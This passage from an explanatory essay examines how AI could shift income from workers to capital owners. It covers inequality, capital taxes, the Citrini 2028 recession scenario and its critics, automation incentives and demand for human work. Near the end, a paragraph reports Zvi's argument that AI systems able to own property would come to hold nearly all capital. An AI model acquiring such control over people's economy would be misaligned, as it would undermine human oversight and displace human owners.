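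Korinek and Suh point out that people can build more chips and chip factories, so a shortage of them is temporary. Minerals, land and energy could set a more lasting limit. Trammell and Patel estimate that owners of natural resources receive about 5 percent of the world's income, with few signs of a rise. That suggests these limits are still far away. But the share was much larger in the distant past, and Trammell and Patel expect it to become large again if solar panels and robot factories ever fill the world.

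A shortage of resources helps workers by slowing the growth of compute, so the labour share falls less. But it also raises the price of what they need for their own work, such as the farmers' land.

### Who owns the compute?

Once wages are a small part of income, people's incomes depend mostly on what they own. Trammell and Patel measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income, 0.75 for wealth and probably well over 0.9 for shares in public companies. The highest national income Gini they know of is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

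The richest 1 percent of Americans own 54 percent of the public shares that households hold, and the poorest half own 1 percent. Suppose the 100 workers in the earlier example owned the compute in the same proportions:

| Compute | Average income, poorest 50 people | Income of the richest person |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.04 | 110 |
| 900 | 2.36 | 974 |
| 9,900 | 5.96 | 10,694 |

The poorest half end up almost three times as well off, because even 1 percent of a huge income is more than they had before. The richest person's income grows 97-fold.

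Trammell and Patel think the real gap between rich and poor could keep widening. Many people's main asset is a house, which isn't used to make or run AI. The fastest-growing AI companies are often private, so ordinary savers can't buy their shares. Rich people also tend to earn higher returns on their savings. In an AK economy, accumulating capital no longer narrows the gap by raising wages. Poor countries would have a similar problem, because they have caught up with rich ones largely by bringing in equipment for their underused workers.

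Their main remedy is a steeply progressive tax on capital, which they think would have to be global. Taxing natural resources would do less harm but could raise only about 5 percent of income. A capital tax has a serious drawback in an AK economy, where less saving permanently slows growth. If the tax led owners to reinvest 46 percent of output instead of 56, growth in Korinek and Suh's economy would fall from 18 to 13 percent a year. After 20 years, output would be 11.5 times its original level instead of 27.

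The tax would have to be global because capital can move so easily. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries, one of them raises its tax, and the investor puts all new investment in the other. The low-tax country would have twice as much of the capital after about a decade if the return is 5 percent a year, and after a year if the return is 100 percent.

The economist Brian Albrecht disagrees with both the forecast and the remedy. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), he argues that the labour share reaches zero only if capital keeps earning more than it costs to own, however much of it there is. That cost includes wear, obsolescence and the return savers want for waiting. If AI hardware loses 30 percent of its value each year and savers want 3 percent, the hardware has to keep earning 33 percent a year for ever. Otherwise the capital share might rise to 60 or 70 percent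 and stop.

Rapid progress in AI makes this harder because, while it makes machines better substitutes for people, it also makes last year's machines obsolete. The machines in Korinek and Suh's model earn 50 percent a year, which is enough. But if 30 percent of them became worthless each year and people still saved 56 percent of their income, the number of machines would shrink by 2 percent a year. Data centres that earn back their cost in a year easily meet Albrecht's threshold today, but it is unclear whether they still would if there were a thousand times as many.

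Albrecht also argues that workers would pay the tax through lower wages. If savers insist on a certain return after tax, they build fewer machines until the return before tax rises enough to cover the tax, and having fewer machines lowers wages. Global coordination doesn't prevent this, because people can still avoid the tax by saving less.

This is right as long as workers are scarce. In the previous section's example of one worker whose machines take over 60 percent of the tasks, the wage is 2.83 if owners accept a return of 0.50. A 23 percent tax on what machines earn would raise the return owners need to 0.65, and the wage would fall to 1.91. The tax would bring in about 0.66, so the worker would be worse off even if the government gave them all of it.

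After full automation, the objection is much weaker. The wage in the AK economy is 0.5 regardless of the number of machines, so building fewer doesn't lower it. In the example with 900 units of compute, the same 23 percent tax would raise 414, about twice the total wages of 200. The tax would slow growth, and if AI were also doing the science, it would slow wage growth too.

A capital tax that comes too early hurts the people it is meant to help. A flat tax on consumption, paid out equally to everyone, avoids this problem because it takes the same share whether people spend now or later, which gives them no reason to save less. Trammell and Patel added this point to their essay in January 2026. They object that the tax would share out income but would not stop a few people from eventually owning nearly all the capital.

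## Can the economy keep growing if displaced workers spend less?

The growth models discussed so far assume that people buy everything the economy can produce. But workers spend most of their pay, so a firm that replaces its staff with AI reduces other firms' sales. Aggregate demand (total spending by households, firms, government and foreigners) could then fall while the economy becomes able to produce more.

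### A memo from 2028

In February 2026 Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, published *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026), an imaginary account of this happening. It is written as a memo to investors from June 2028, when American unemployment has reached 10.2 percent and share prices are down 38 percent from their peak. The firm calls it "a scenario, not a prediction". Investors still took it seriously, and Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) partly attributes that week's fall in the stock market to it.

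In the scenario, AI agents become good enough to do office work. Companies lay off staff, their profits rise, and they put the savings into more AI, which allows more layoffs. Laid-off workers spend less, or take worse-paid work such as driving for Uber, which pushes down wages there too. Companies that sell to consumers lose revenue and respond by replacing more people with AI. CitriniResearch argues that ordinary recessions end because interest rates fall and firms start building again, but that this one has "no natural brake" because AI keeps getting cheaper.

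The trouble spreads to lenders in 2027. Software companies default on their loans because their customers can now write their own software. People with excellent credit struggle to pay mortgages they took out on salaries they no longer earn.

The scenario's estimate of how much job losses would reduce spending looks too high. CitriniResearch says that white-collar workers account for about 75 percent of discretionary spending (spending on nonessentials), and that losing 2 percent of white-collar jobs would cut this spending by 3 to 4 percent. If the people who lost those jobs were typical white-collar workers and stopped all such spending, it would fall by only 1.5 percent. The rest would have to come from job losses among the highest earners, or from people who still have jobs cutting back because they fear losing them.

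### Following $30 million

CitriniResearch gives the example of a company that cuts its annual spending on employees from $100 million to $70 million and raises its spending on AI from $5 million to $20 million. Its AI budget quadruples, but its total costs fall from $105 million to $90 million. In the scenario, the data-centre boom continues despite weak consumer spending because companies pay for AI with money cut from payroll.

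Of the $30 million the company saves on pay, half buys AI, and the other half becomes profit or lower prices. The effect on sales at other businesses depends on how much people spend. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas assumes that workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar and owners spend 20. The table uses those rates and assumes that the AI supplier spends all its extra revenue, on inputs such as chips and electricity, and that none of the displaced workers has found a new job yet.

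| Change in other businesses' sales, $ million a year | Company cuts its prices | Owners keep the profit and save most of it | Owners spend or invest all the profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laid-off workers | −27 | −27 | −27 |
| AI supplier | +15 | +15 | +15 |
| Customers or owners | +13.5 | +3 | +15 |
| Total | +1.5 | −9 | +3 |

Total sales fall only if the owners save most of the profit and people overall want to save more than companies, households and governments want to borrow and spend. The $12 million the owners save goes into shares, bonds or a bank account. If another company borrows it to build a hotel, that spending makes up for the missing $9 million.

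Spending could also fall if the AI supplier kept some of its $15 million as profit, or if it had spare servers and bought little except electricity. In 2026 this effect was probably small, because the largest suppliers were spending nearly everything they earned and borrowing more. But much of the money they spend leaves the United States, since most servers come from abroad.

American workers' total pay can fall even if total spending doesn't. Suppose the company cuts its prices and the AI supplier spends its $15 million on data centres. By the earlier estimates, American workers get about 48 cents of each dollar of consumer spending and 16 to 27 cents of each dollar spent on data centres. Other businesses then sell $1.5 million more but pay American workers $2 million to $4 million less, on top of the $30 million the company no longer pays. Workers' total pay recovers only if somebody hires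 the people who lost their jobs.

### The replies

The trading firm Citadel Securities (2026) replied within days, first arguing that companies will adopt AI much more slowly than it improves. New technologies usually spread slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, because reorganising a company is expensive and the most profitable uses come first. Survey data from the St. Louis Fed showed that daily use of AI at work was fairly stable, and job adverts for software engineers had risen 11 percent in a year. These figures are from early 2026, so they are weak evidence about the more capable agents that came later. Lichtenberg (2026) reports that the firm's founder, Ken Griffin, had called AI "garbage" but went home "depressed" after seeing what it could do.

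Citadel Securities also points out that replacing office workers would take far more compute than companies use today. Demand would push up the price of compute, and firms would keep workers wherever they were cheaper. The memory shortage of 2026 shows that compute can become more expensive. But this protects only jobs that pay less than the compute-equivalent wage, which falls as compute gets cheaper.

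The firm's third argument comes from national accounting. Every dollar of output is also a dollar of spending by somebody, so output can't keep rising while total spending collapses. This rules out a lasting version of what CitriniResearch calls "Ghost GDP", output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates through the economy. A recession is still possible, because output and spending would fall together. In the scenario, AI investment supports output in 2026 and output falls in 2027, which is consistent with the accounts.

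In *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, the economist Paul Krugman compares the memo to Orson Welles's 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion, which frightened thousands of listeners. He accepts that AI may disrupt many businesses, partly because the economist Mike Konczal has described how it changed parts of his work. But Krugman argues that productivity gains lower prices, which leaves other people with more to spend. For example, streaming wiped out video rental shops within a few years without causing a recession.

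Krugman thinks AI could cause a recession only if the people and firms it hurt were so deep in debt that they had to cut their spending by more than everyone else increased theirs. He says there is no evidence of this. The second half of the scenario is about this kind of debt, so the disagreement is partly about how much damage a wave of defaults would do. In the table, though, spending falls without any debt, because money moves from people who spend most of their income to people who save most of it.

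Others stress the people who keep their jobs. In *Good Things Are Good*, Barro imagines a married couple, both nurses, whose patients need them as much as ever and who pay less for insurance and many other things. With unemployment at 10.2 percent, nearly nine in ten workers would still have a job. The economist Noah Smith (2026), in *The Citrini post is just a scary bedtime story*, thinks AI probably won't crash the economy and that governments know what to do if it does. According to Westenberg, in *Everything is (going to be) awesome*, Smith also objected that the scenario has no explicit economic model, so readers can't see which assumptions cause the spiral.

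### How much could spending fall?

Imas's model starts with an island where 100 workers and 10 owners live on fish and coconuts. Each owner eats 10 fish and 10 coconuts a day and wants no more. Once machines do all the fishing and harvesting, the workers earn nothing. The machines could produce 10,000 units a day, but the owners want only 200, so most of the machines stand idle.

In a more general version, output depends on how much people buy:

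output = baseline spending ÷ (1 − share of extra income that people spend)

Baseline spending is what people would buy whatever their income. In Imas's example, baseline spending is 38 and workers receive 60 percent of income. People spend an average of 62 cents of each extra dollar and leave 38 cents unspent, so output is 38 ÷ 0.38 = 100. AI then cuts workers' share of income to 5 percent and prices by 30 percent. Cheaper goods raise baseline spending to 40, but with less income going to workers, people spend an average of only 23.5 cents of each extra dollar. Output falls to 40 ÷ 0.765, or about 52, although the economy could produce far more than before.

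This result depends heavily on baseline spending rising by only 2. If it roughly doubled, to about 77, output wouldn't fall. Marginal Revolution's *Is there an aggregate demand problem in an AGI world?* (2026) argues for a large rise, because very rapid progress would create incredible new things to buy. Imas also thinks people would find new things to want, and that governments would step in before workers' share fell so far. He concludes that AI probably won't make the economy shrink, but that weak demand could slow its growth.

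### Can machine makers be each other's customers?

If owners don't want more consumer goods, companies could still sell machines to one another. The Russian economist Mikhail Tugan-Baranovsky argued in the 1890s that an economy can keep growing this way even if consumption shrinks, as long as investment goes to each industry in the right proportions. He later imagined an economy with only one worker left, who uses all the machinery to make new machines and the owners' consumer goods.

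In *The Accumulation of Capital* (1913), Rosa Luxemburg rejected the idea that capitalists could sustain growth by buying from one another. She saw no point in digging more coal to make more iron to build more machines for digging coal. She argued that capitalists would expand only if they expected to find customers, and concluded that they had to sell to people outside the capitalist economy, such as peasants and the inhabitants of colonies.

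The growth formula for the AK economy helps to settle the argument. Turned round, it gives the investment an economy needs if it is to use all its machines as it grows:

investment as a share of output = capital per unit of output × (growth rate + rate of wear)

Before AI, the economy in Imas's example has 3 units of capital for each unit of output, and 5 percent of that capital wears out each year. Investing 15 percent of output replaces what wears out, so the economy stays the same size. After the labour share collapses, owners save so much that investment would have to exceed 50 percent of output. The economy would then need to grow by nearly 12 percent a year to use all the new machines. If companies don't expect that growth, they won't build the machines, and output in the example falls to about 37.

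Tugan-Baranovsky was therefore right that investment can replace consumption, but only in an economy that grows extremely fast. Korinek and Suh's fully automated economy, for example, invests 56 percent of output and grows 18 percent a year. Luxemburg had a point about motives, because each owner has a reason to build only if others are building too.

Some owners may keep building even if consumer sales grow little, perhaps because they value wealth for its own sake or fear that a rival will build better AI. That could keep investment high for years, but it could fall quickly if a few companies changed their minds.

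American investment in AI is already supporting demand, and Citi's *Global Resilience* (2026) describes it as a major driver of global growth. But Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, doubts that it alone kept the United States out of recession in 2025. He thinks rising share prices, which encourage shareholders to spend, have supported demand more than AI investment has. He expects AI-driven spending to be fragile, and a fall in share prices could reduce investment and consumer spending at the same time.

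### Do firms automate too much?

In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) show why companies might lay off workers even if they can all see that doing so will hurt sales.

Suppose seven identical firms compete in an industry. A worker costs $100,000 a year and AI that does the same job costs $30,000, so each replacement saves $70,000. A worker who loses a job makes up $30,000 of the lost pay through other work or benefits, and spends half of any income on the industry's products. Each replacement therefore reduces the industry's sales by $35,000. The firm that replaced the worker loses only $5,000 of this, and its six rivals together lose the other $30,000.

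Each further job is also harder to automate. Suppose fitting AI into the business costs $1,000 for a job at the 1 percent mark, $2,000 at the 2 percent mark, and so on. Each firm gains $65,000 from a replacement before this cost, so it stops after automating 65 percent of its jobs. As a group, the firms gain only $35,000 from each replacement before this cost and would do best to stop at 35 percent. For every 100 employees a firm started with, its yearly profit rises by about $160,000 if all firms automate 65 percent of their jobs, compared with about $610,000 if they all stop at 35 percent.

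A firm that didn't automate would still lose sales because of its rivals' layoffs. Firms automate more excessively when they have more competitors, because each bears a smaller share of the sales lost through its own layoffs. A monopolist would bear the whole loss and wouldn't automate too much. If displaced workers find better-paid jobs, automation increases sales and firms do too little of it.

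A tax on profits or a universal basic income wouldn't change how many jobs firms automate, because neither affects what a firm saves by replacing one more worker. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas recommend a tax on each automated job, set in this example at $30,000, the amount that rivals lose. They note that firms might automate abroad if only one country imposed the tax.

In the basic model, prices and profits fall but output doesn't. The model leaves out whatever the AI supplier does with its $30,000. If owners spent half of their profits on the industry's products, firms would automate about 61 percent of jobs instead of 65.

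Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say falling profits during mass layoffs would be the sign of the trap. American corporate profits were still growing in the second quarter of 2026, so this sign had not appeared at the national level by then.

### What interest rates and public spending can do

Central banks usually respond to weak spending by cutting interest rates, which makes saving less attractive and investment cheaper. Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, show how much this response could matter. In their model, workers spend all their income, while owners save more as they get richer. AI raises the share of tasks that machines do from 40 to 43 percent, which lets the economy produce 10 percent more in the long run. The table shows where the economy ends up, with output before AI set at 100.

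| | Before | Central bank keeps interest rates the same | Central bank maintains full employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 93 | 110 |
| Workers' income | 60 | 53 | 63 |
| Owners' income | 40 | 40 | 47 |
| Labour share | 60% | 57% | 57% |

The labour share falls to 57 percent whatever the central bank does. Demand determines whether output is 93 or 110, and therefore whether workers end up worse or better off. If interest rates stay the same, the economy shrinks, but owners get a larger share of it and their income doesn't change, so workers bear the whole loss.

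Keeping everyone employed is harder than the table suggests. Firms' demand for labour falls at first, so full employment requires lower real wages. Employers rarely cut pay in dollars, so prices have to rise, and the central bank must tolerate some inflation. Workers also consume less until firms have built enough machines. The interest rate that keeps the economy at full employment rises during the investment boom, then falls because workers have less to spend. If it falls below zero, the central bank can't cut rates far enough. Fornaro and Wolf suggest that governments subsidise employment or cut taxes on pay, which would make workers cheaper to hire and leave them with more to spend.

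Public spending can also put idle savings to use. If the example company's owners save $12 million, the government could borrow that money and give it to the laid-off workers. If the workers spent 90 percent of it, other businesses' sales would rise by $1.8 million overall instead of falling by $9 million. Borrowing should be fairly cheap when savers can't find enough other uses for their money.

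CitriniResearch objects that governments would act too slowly. The American government gets most of its revenue from taxes on pay, so its revenue would fall just as more people needed help. In the scenario, revenue is 12 percent below forecasts by early 2028 and politicians are still arguing about a tax on AI. Citadel Securities expects democracies to respond before things get that bad. Imas suggests a fund that gives everyone a stake in capital, which would support spending without discouraging investment as a tax on AI companies might.

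These policies can fix a shortage of demand without restoring the labour share. Britain's early industrial revolution shows that workers can fall behind even when demand is sufficient, since output per person rose for decades while wages stagnated. The economist Robert Allen called this "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, who wrote about it at the time. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, reports that some commentators see it as a milder version of the Citrini scenario, and that Allen thinks the United States and Britain have been in another such pause since the early 1970s. During a pause like this the economy has enough customers, so cutting interest rates would mostly raise prices.

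### The scenario's autumn and the real one

CitriniResearch's unemployment rate of 10.2 percent is for June 2028, but some of its claims are about autumn 2026.

| | Scenario, autumn 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Demand for workers | Job openings down 15 percent in a year, to below 5.5 million | Adverts on Indeed up 2.8 percent in the year to October |
| Unemployment | About 1.7 unemployed people for each opening, or roughly 5.5 percent | 4.2 percent in June |
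| Output per hour | Fastest growth since the 1950s | Up 2.4 percent in a year, slightly above average |
| Interest rates | Long-term rates start to fall | Federal Reserve resumed raising its rate in September |

The scenario's unemployment rate is an estimate based on a labour force of about 170 million. Indeed's count of job adverts differs from the official count of openings, but the gap between a 15 percent fall and a small rise is too large for that difference to explain.

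The low unemployment rate is less reassuring than it looks, because KPMG (2026) attributes June's fall mainly to people leaving the labour force, especially those in their late twenties. Knapp (2026), in *June Payroll Preview*, thought a rebound in job openings looked fragile because it was mostly at small businesses. Still, the weakness was slow hiring rather than mass layoffs. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's economist Peter McCrory had seen no significant effect of AI on the American labour market by July.

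CitriniResearch also imagined the S&P 500, an index of large American companies' shares, reaching nearly 8,000 in October 2026, with the crash coming more than a year later. Share prices in autumn 2026 are a poor test of the scenario, because people who expect AI to make everyone richer also expected them to rise.

The scenario was closer on investment and pay. It has the largest cloud companies spending $150 billion to $200 billion a quarter on data centres, and the four biggest spent more than $210 billion between July and September. It also has real wages falling for most of 2026, and hourly pay did fall after inflation in the second quarter, but that was because prices rose quickly. According to BIS's *Progress and peril*, war in the Middle East had closed the Strait of Hormuz and caused an energy crisis.

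Interest rates are the clearest difference. According to McKinsey's *Global Economics Intelligence executive summary, September 2026* (2026), central banks are mainly concerned about inflation, the opposite of what a collapse in spending would produce. Fornaro and Wolf's model predicts rapid productivity growth, weak hiring and high inflation at the start of an AI boom, but the energy crisis is a simpler explanation for the inflation in 2026.

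The American economy therefore had enough demand in late 2026, but the labour share was still falling. CitriniResearch describes workers' share of GDP dropping by 10 points in four years. The official share for nonfarm businesses, a slightly different measure, fell by about 0.85 points in the year to the third quarter, roughly a third of that pace.

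## Will the owners of compute spend their income on human work?

The American economy had plenty of customers in late 2026, but customers help workers only if they buy something that workers make. The most hopeful version of the historical claim is that if AI makes nearly everything else cheap, the owners of compute can spend their growing incomes on things that only people can provide. This argument depends entirely on the fourth condition, that spending elsewhere creates work people still do best, so it can hold even if compute employs no one.

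### Why songs get dearer

Human-intrinsic goods are goods that people value partly because a person made or performed them, such as a live concert. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas calls the part of the economy that provides them the relational sector. He includes teachers, nurses, therapists and hotel staff, because their attention is part of what the customer pays for. His opening example is Starbucks, which tried running its cafés with fewer staff and more machines, decided this was a mistake and is now hiring more baristas per store.

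Such work also becomes more expensive as machines improve, which economists call the Baumol effect, after William Baumol. Suppose an hour of work produces either one chair or one song, so the two cost the same. Better tools then let a worker make ten chairs an hour. A song now has to cost as much as ten chairs, or singers would earn more by making chairs. If people want one song with every chair, the share of their spending that goes to songs rises from 50 to 91 percent, even though singing hasn't improved. If they were happy to swap songs for more chairs, the share would fall.

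Rising incomes have the same effect if human work is a luxury, meaning that people spend a larger share of their budget on it as they get richer. Imas cites an estimate by Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri that income explains over 75 percent of the long shift from farming to manufacturing and services, and changing prices about a quarter. In 2022 the richest fifth of American households spent 4.3 times as much overall as the poorest fifth, and the gap was much larger for restaurants, entertainment and education.

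### A song worth 800 machine-made goods

Trammell works out how far this could go in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). In his example, a person's wellbeing depends on machine-made goods (K) and human work (L):

wellbeing = 10 × (1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L)

In this example, machine-made goods can provide up to 10 points of wellbeing and human work at most 1, so people don't value human work much and could live well without it.

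Prices are proportional to the benefit of one more unit, which is 10e^−K for machine-made goods and e^−L for human work. The supply of human work is limited, so Trammell fixes L at 1, which keeps the benefit of one more unit at about 0.37. Spending on each good is therefore proportional to its quantity times the benefit of one more unit.

| Machine-made goods per person | Benefit of one more | Spending on machine-made goods | Spending on human work | Labour share of spending |
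|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.68 | 3.68 | 0.37 | 9% |
| 5 | 0.067 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 52% |
| 10 | 0.0005 | 0.005 | 0.37 | 99% |

At first a unit of human work costs a tenth as much as a unit of machine-made goods, but when there are 10 units of machine-made goods per person, it costs about 810 times as much. The same would happen with any preferences that limit how much wellbeing machine-made goods can add. Eventually their price falls by more than half each time their quantity doubles, so people spend less on them in total.

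Human work is also a luxury in this example. With 5 units of machine-made goods per person, someone on the average income spends about half of it on human work, and the very richest spend about five-sixths of theirs. Someone on less than 38 percent of the average income buys none.

Most growth models can't produce this result because they have only one good, "output", which people can either consume or turn into machines. In such a model the labour share stays high only if people are needed to make both machines and the things people consume, and it is much harder to believe that this will always be true of machines. Models that add all consumption together also generally assume that rich and poor divide their budgets in the same way, which rules out luxuries.

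Trammell therefore separates the robots that build more robots without human help from those that make consumer goods, which people enjoy alongside human work. With the numbers from Korinek and Suh's fully automated economy, the number of robots grows by 18 percent a year. Machine-made goods per person would then grow from 1 to 10 units in about 14 years, and the labour share of consumer spending would rise from 9 to 99 percent. In Korinek and Suh's own model, the same growth drives the labour share to zero. Automating robot production helps workers in Trammell's version because it makes machine-made goods plentiful sooner.

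### Why the share may fall anyway

Trammell doesn't expect his example to come true. He thinks demand for human-intrinsic goods will slow the fall in the labour share but won't reverse it.

The owners of compute could spend their income on scarce things other than human work, such as natural beaches, historical artefacts and new products that patents keep in short supply. Americans spend 1.1 percent of GDP on arts, entertainment and recreation, and pay in that sector is less than 0.6 percent of GDP. Mining makes up 1.2 percent of GDP.

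Those figures leave out most of the jobs Imas has in mind. He counts nearly 50 million Americans working in education, care, hospitality and similar services, close to 30 percent of the labour force. But many of them have these jobs because no machine can do the work yet. His count is a better guide to how many jobs might survive because people want a human to do them than to how many already exist for that reason.

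Contests can also use up money. Weapons and lawyers are useful mainly if you have more or better ones than the other side. If doubling everyone's supply halves the price, the share of spending that goes to a contest never shrinks, so the labour share can't approach 100 percent. If the side with the bigger army always wins, military spending could take a growing share of income indefinitely. Legal spending may be different, because once both sides have enough good lawyers, the evidence mostly decides the case.

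Some people may also never have enough of what machines can do. They might want to live longer, or pay for research into new products. Trammell's clearest example is a total utilitarian, who thinks every additional happy life makes the world better and could use machines to create happy artificial minds. If everyone in his example valued this at 0.1 points per unit of capital, the benefit of one more unit would never fall below 0.1. The labour share would be 27 percent instead of 99 with 10 units of capital per person, and under 4 percent with 100 units.

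Human services also take time to enjoy. Suppose a concert gives you 1 point of wellbeing an hour, and machine-made entertainment improves from half a point to 2 points. You would stop going to concerts even if they were free, because you could spend the time on something better. Trammell compares this with horses, which most people wouldn't go back to riding for transport even at no charge. Of the arguments here, only this one implies that the level of wages could fall as well as the labour share, because performers can't charge for a performance that nobody wants to spend an hour on.

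His last reason is that inventors keep finding new things to sell. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have predicted that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts and would spend the rest of their money on singers. Mongolians still spend almost nothing on singers, because they can buy cars and phones. Original Coca-Cola made up over half of American soda sales in 1940 and makes up less than a fifth today. Americans drink far more soda than in 1940, but much of the increase has come from new drinks.

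Imas replies that craftsmen lost out to factories when most households were too poor to pay extra for a handmade chair. He expects people to want the human version again once basic goods are cheap enough, and points to the handmade clothes and personal chefs of today's billionaires. Trammell answers in the comments on Imas's essay that we are already hundreds of times richer than people in the Dark Ages, and that we can't learn from rich people's budgets today about goods that nobody has invented yet.

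Trammell and Imas both cite the economist Joachim Hubmer, who found that richer American households spend more of their budgets on labour-intensive goods, yet labour's share of national income fell as the country grew richer. Hubmer attributes this to technology, which kept creating new uses for capital. His findings support Trammell on the labour share, but Imas accepts that the share may fall. He claims that human work will remain a substantial part of the economy, and nursing and teaching are better examples of this than singing. Whether he is right depends on how many people would still want a human nurse if a robot were just as good.

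### What do people pay for a human?

The technology analyst Ben Thompson thinks people will always want other people. In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, a reply to Trammell and Patel, he argues that new kinds of work will appear, as they did when machines took over farming, partly because people will value work for being done by humans. He expects AI art to make human art more valuable. He notes that Sora, OpenAI's video app, had fallen to 59th in the App Store, behind more than ten social apps full of content made by people.

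App rankings show what people like to look at, which is different from what they will pay for. Thompson's main example is podcasting, but one podcaster can reach millions of listeners at almost no extra cost, so a taste for human voices could make a few people rich without employing many others. Trammell similarly argues that the labour share could stay well above zero because of a few top entertainers while everyone else's wages shrank as a fraction of GDP.

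The experimental evidence is mixed. When Imas and Graelin Mandel asked people to bid for art prints, people bid 44 percent more for a human artist's print if it was the only copy, but 21 percent more for an AI print, apparently because anything made with AI seemed easy to reproduce. Part of the appeal of human art was owning something that others couldn't have, which may matter less to someone choosing a nurse.

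People may also prefer human work without paying more for it. Consumers in one study valued art made by people more highly than AI art (ECU, *Research reveals consumers value human-created art over AI art*, 2026). In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) gave 654 people a short story labelled as written by either a human or an AI. Readers rated the AI-labelled story lower, but they spent as much time reading it and were willing to pay as much to finish it.

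The results of the largest of these tests are unfavorable to human work. In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) set up a market for simple computer games with 1,025 Americans. Some participants designed games by instructing an AI coding agent. An AI working alone made other games in a single attempt, without being able to test the result. Players stated, with real money at stake, how much they would pay to play each game instead of a plain black-and-white version.

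In the first study, players offered an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for the human-designed ones. Games by 180 professionals, including game developers and graphic designers, also earned less than the AI's. Both amateurs and professionals expected to beat the AI until they read its idea for a game.

Telling players whether a human or an AI had designed each game made almost no difference. Across the studies, the AI's games earned 6.8 cents more than the human-designed games when players didn't know and 6.0 cents more when they did. Players also offered no more when they learned that their money would go to the human designer.

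An AI wrote the code for every game in this market, though, and the players never met the designers. The experiment is therefore most relevant to work that people buy without meeting its maker, such as illustration, design and software. Conlon and Schwardmann think their results apply to the creative work in many mid-level jobs, but are less sure about markets dominated by stars, such as music and books. They also acknowledge that people might pay more if they knew the maker personally.

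None of these experiments tested work done in the customer's presence, such as nursing or teaching. Imas wants economists to ask customers what they would pay for a service with and without a person doing each part of it, information he says economists don't yet have.

### Spend it or reinvest it?

Even a strong taste for human work helps workers only when owners spend their money on consumption. At present, it makes little difference to workers which they choose, because by Samuels and Senel's figures American workers receive about half of either kind of spending. If machines could build machines without people, investment would pay workers nothing:

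labour share = share of income spent on consumption × share of consumption that pays for human work

If the country consumed 90 percent of its income and spent half of that on human work, the labour share would be 45 percent. If it consumed only 10 percent, the share could not exceed 10 percent, even if people spent all of that on human work.

The owners who reinvest most also end up with most of the income. Suppose two people each own $100 million of compute that earns 20 percent a year. One spends three-quarters of the income on chefs, tutors and musicians, and the other spends a tenth of it on them. Both reinvest the rest.

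| $ million | Start | Year 20 | Year 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spender's wealth | 100 | 265 | 704 |
| Accumulator's wealth | 100 | 2,739 | 75,038 |
| Yearly spending on human work | 17 | 95 | 1,606 |
| Share of their combined income | 43% | 16% | 11% |

Neither of them changes their habits, but the share of their combined income that goes to human work falls towards the accumulator's 10 percent. The musicians still do well, because spending on human work grows more than ninetyfold. Patel gives Mark Zuckerberg as an example of an accumulator. Zuckerberg hires martial arts instructors and dancers, but he keeps most of his wealth in Meta stock and would rather have Meta build more data centres than pay him dividends to spend.

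In Edhan and Hellman's model, automation can become better able to fund its own expansion even when it lowers total output, because it shifts income from workers to capital and AI, whose income funds more of the investment. The model assumes that people save a fixed share of each kind of income, so it can't show whether owners would eventually prefer to spend more.

Imas thinks they would, because once people have had enough of what machines make, the return on building more machines falls and owners have less reason to put off spending. In the same interview, Trammell pointed out that the return also depends on the price of machines. If a robot can build a hundred robots in a year but the price of robots falls by 99 percent, an owner who invests in a robot instead of buying a ballet ticket can afford no more ballet, or other human work, a year later. The 20 percent return in the table therefore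 lasts only if people keep finding valuable new uses for compute.

For a long time, people didn't find new uses for compute fast enough to keep up with its growing supply. The world has perhaps a trillion times as many transistors as it once had, yet Patel cites work by the economist Chad Jones showing that the share of the economy spent on computing has been falling. AI may have changed this. By the middle of 2026, Nvidia's H100 chip cost more to rent than it had three years earlier, although better chips had come out since. Memory and other shortages may explain part of the increase, but if owners were running out of uses for compute, they would see rents fall.

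Owners may also have reasons to accumulate wealth that don't depend on the return they earn. Imas argues that people usually seek wealth to be admired, and that the great industrialists ended up building libraries. Trammell replies that the rich can compete for status by owning more than one another, and that only a few people need to do this for their wealth to outgrow everyone else's. Large fortunes rarely lasted in the past because heirs wasted them or foundations gave them away. Trammell and Patel expect trusts to get better at preventing this. American foundations must spend at least 5 percent of their assets a year, but a foundation earning 20 percent could do that and still grow by about 15 percent a year.

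The owners of compute might not be human. Zvi, in *Dos Capital*, argues that Trammell and Patel simply assume people will keep owning the capital and governments will keep enforcing their property rights. If AI systems could own property, he expects they would end up with nearly all of it, since they would be the best investors. Imas said he sees no reason why an independent AI would prefer to deal with humans. An economy owned by such systems could have customers and grow rapidly, but with very little demand for human work such as concerts.

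Trammell and Patel suggest, as one possible remedy, requiring rich people to spend a minimum share of their wealth, the way foundations must. Zvi doubts that anyone could define spending well enough, and thinks the rule would cause enormous waste. It would also help workers only if the owners chose to buy human work, and they could meet the requirement by buying things made by robots, such as yachts.
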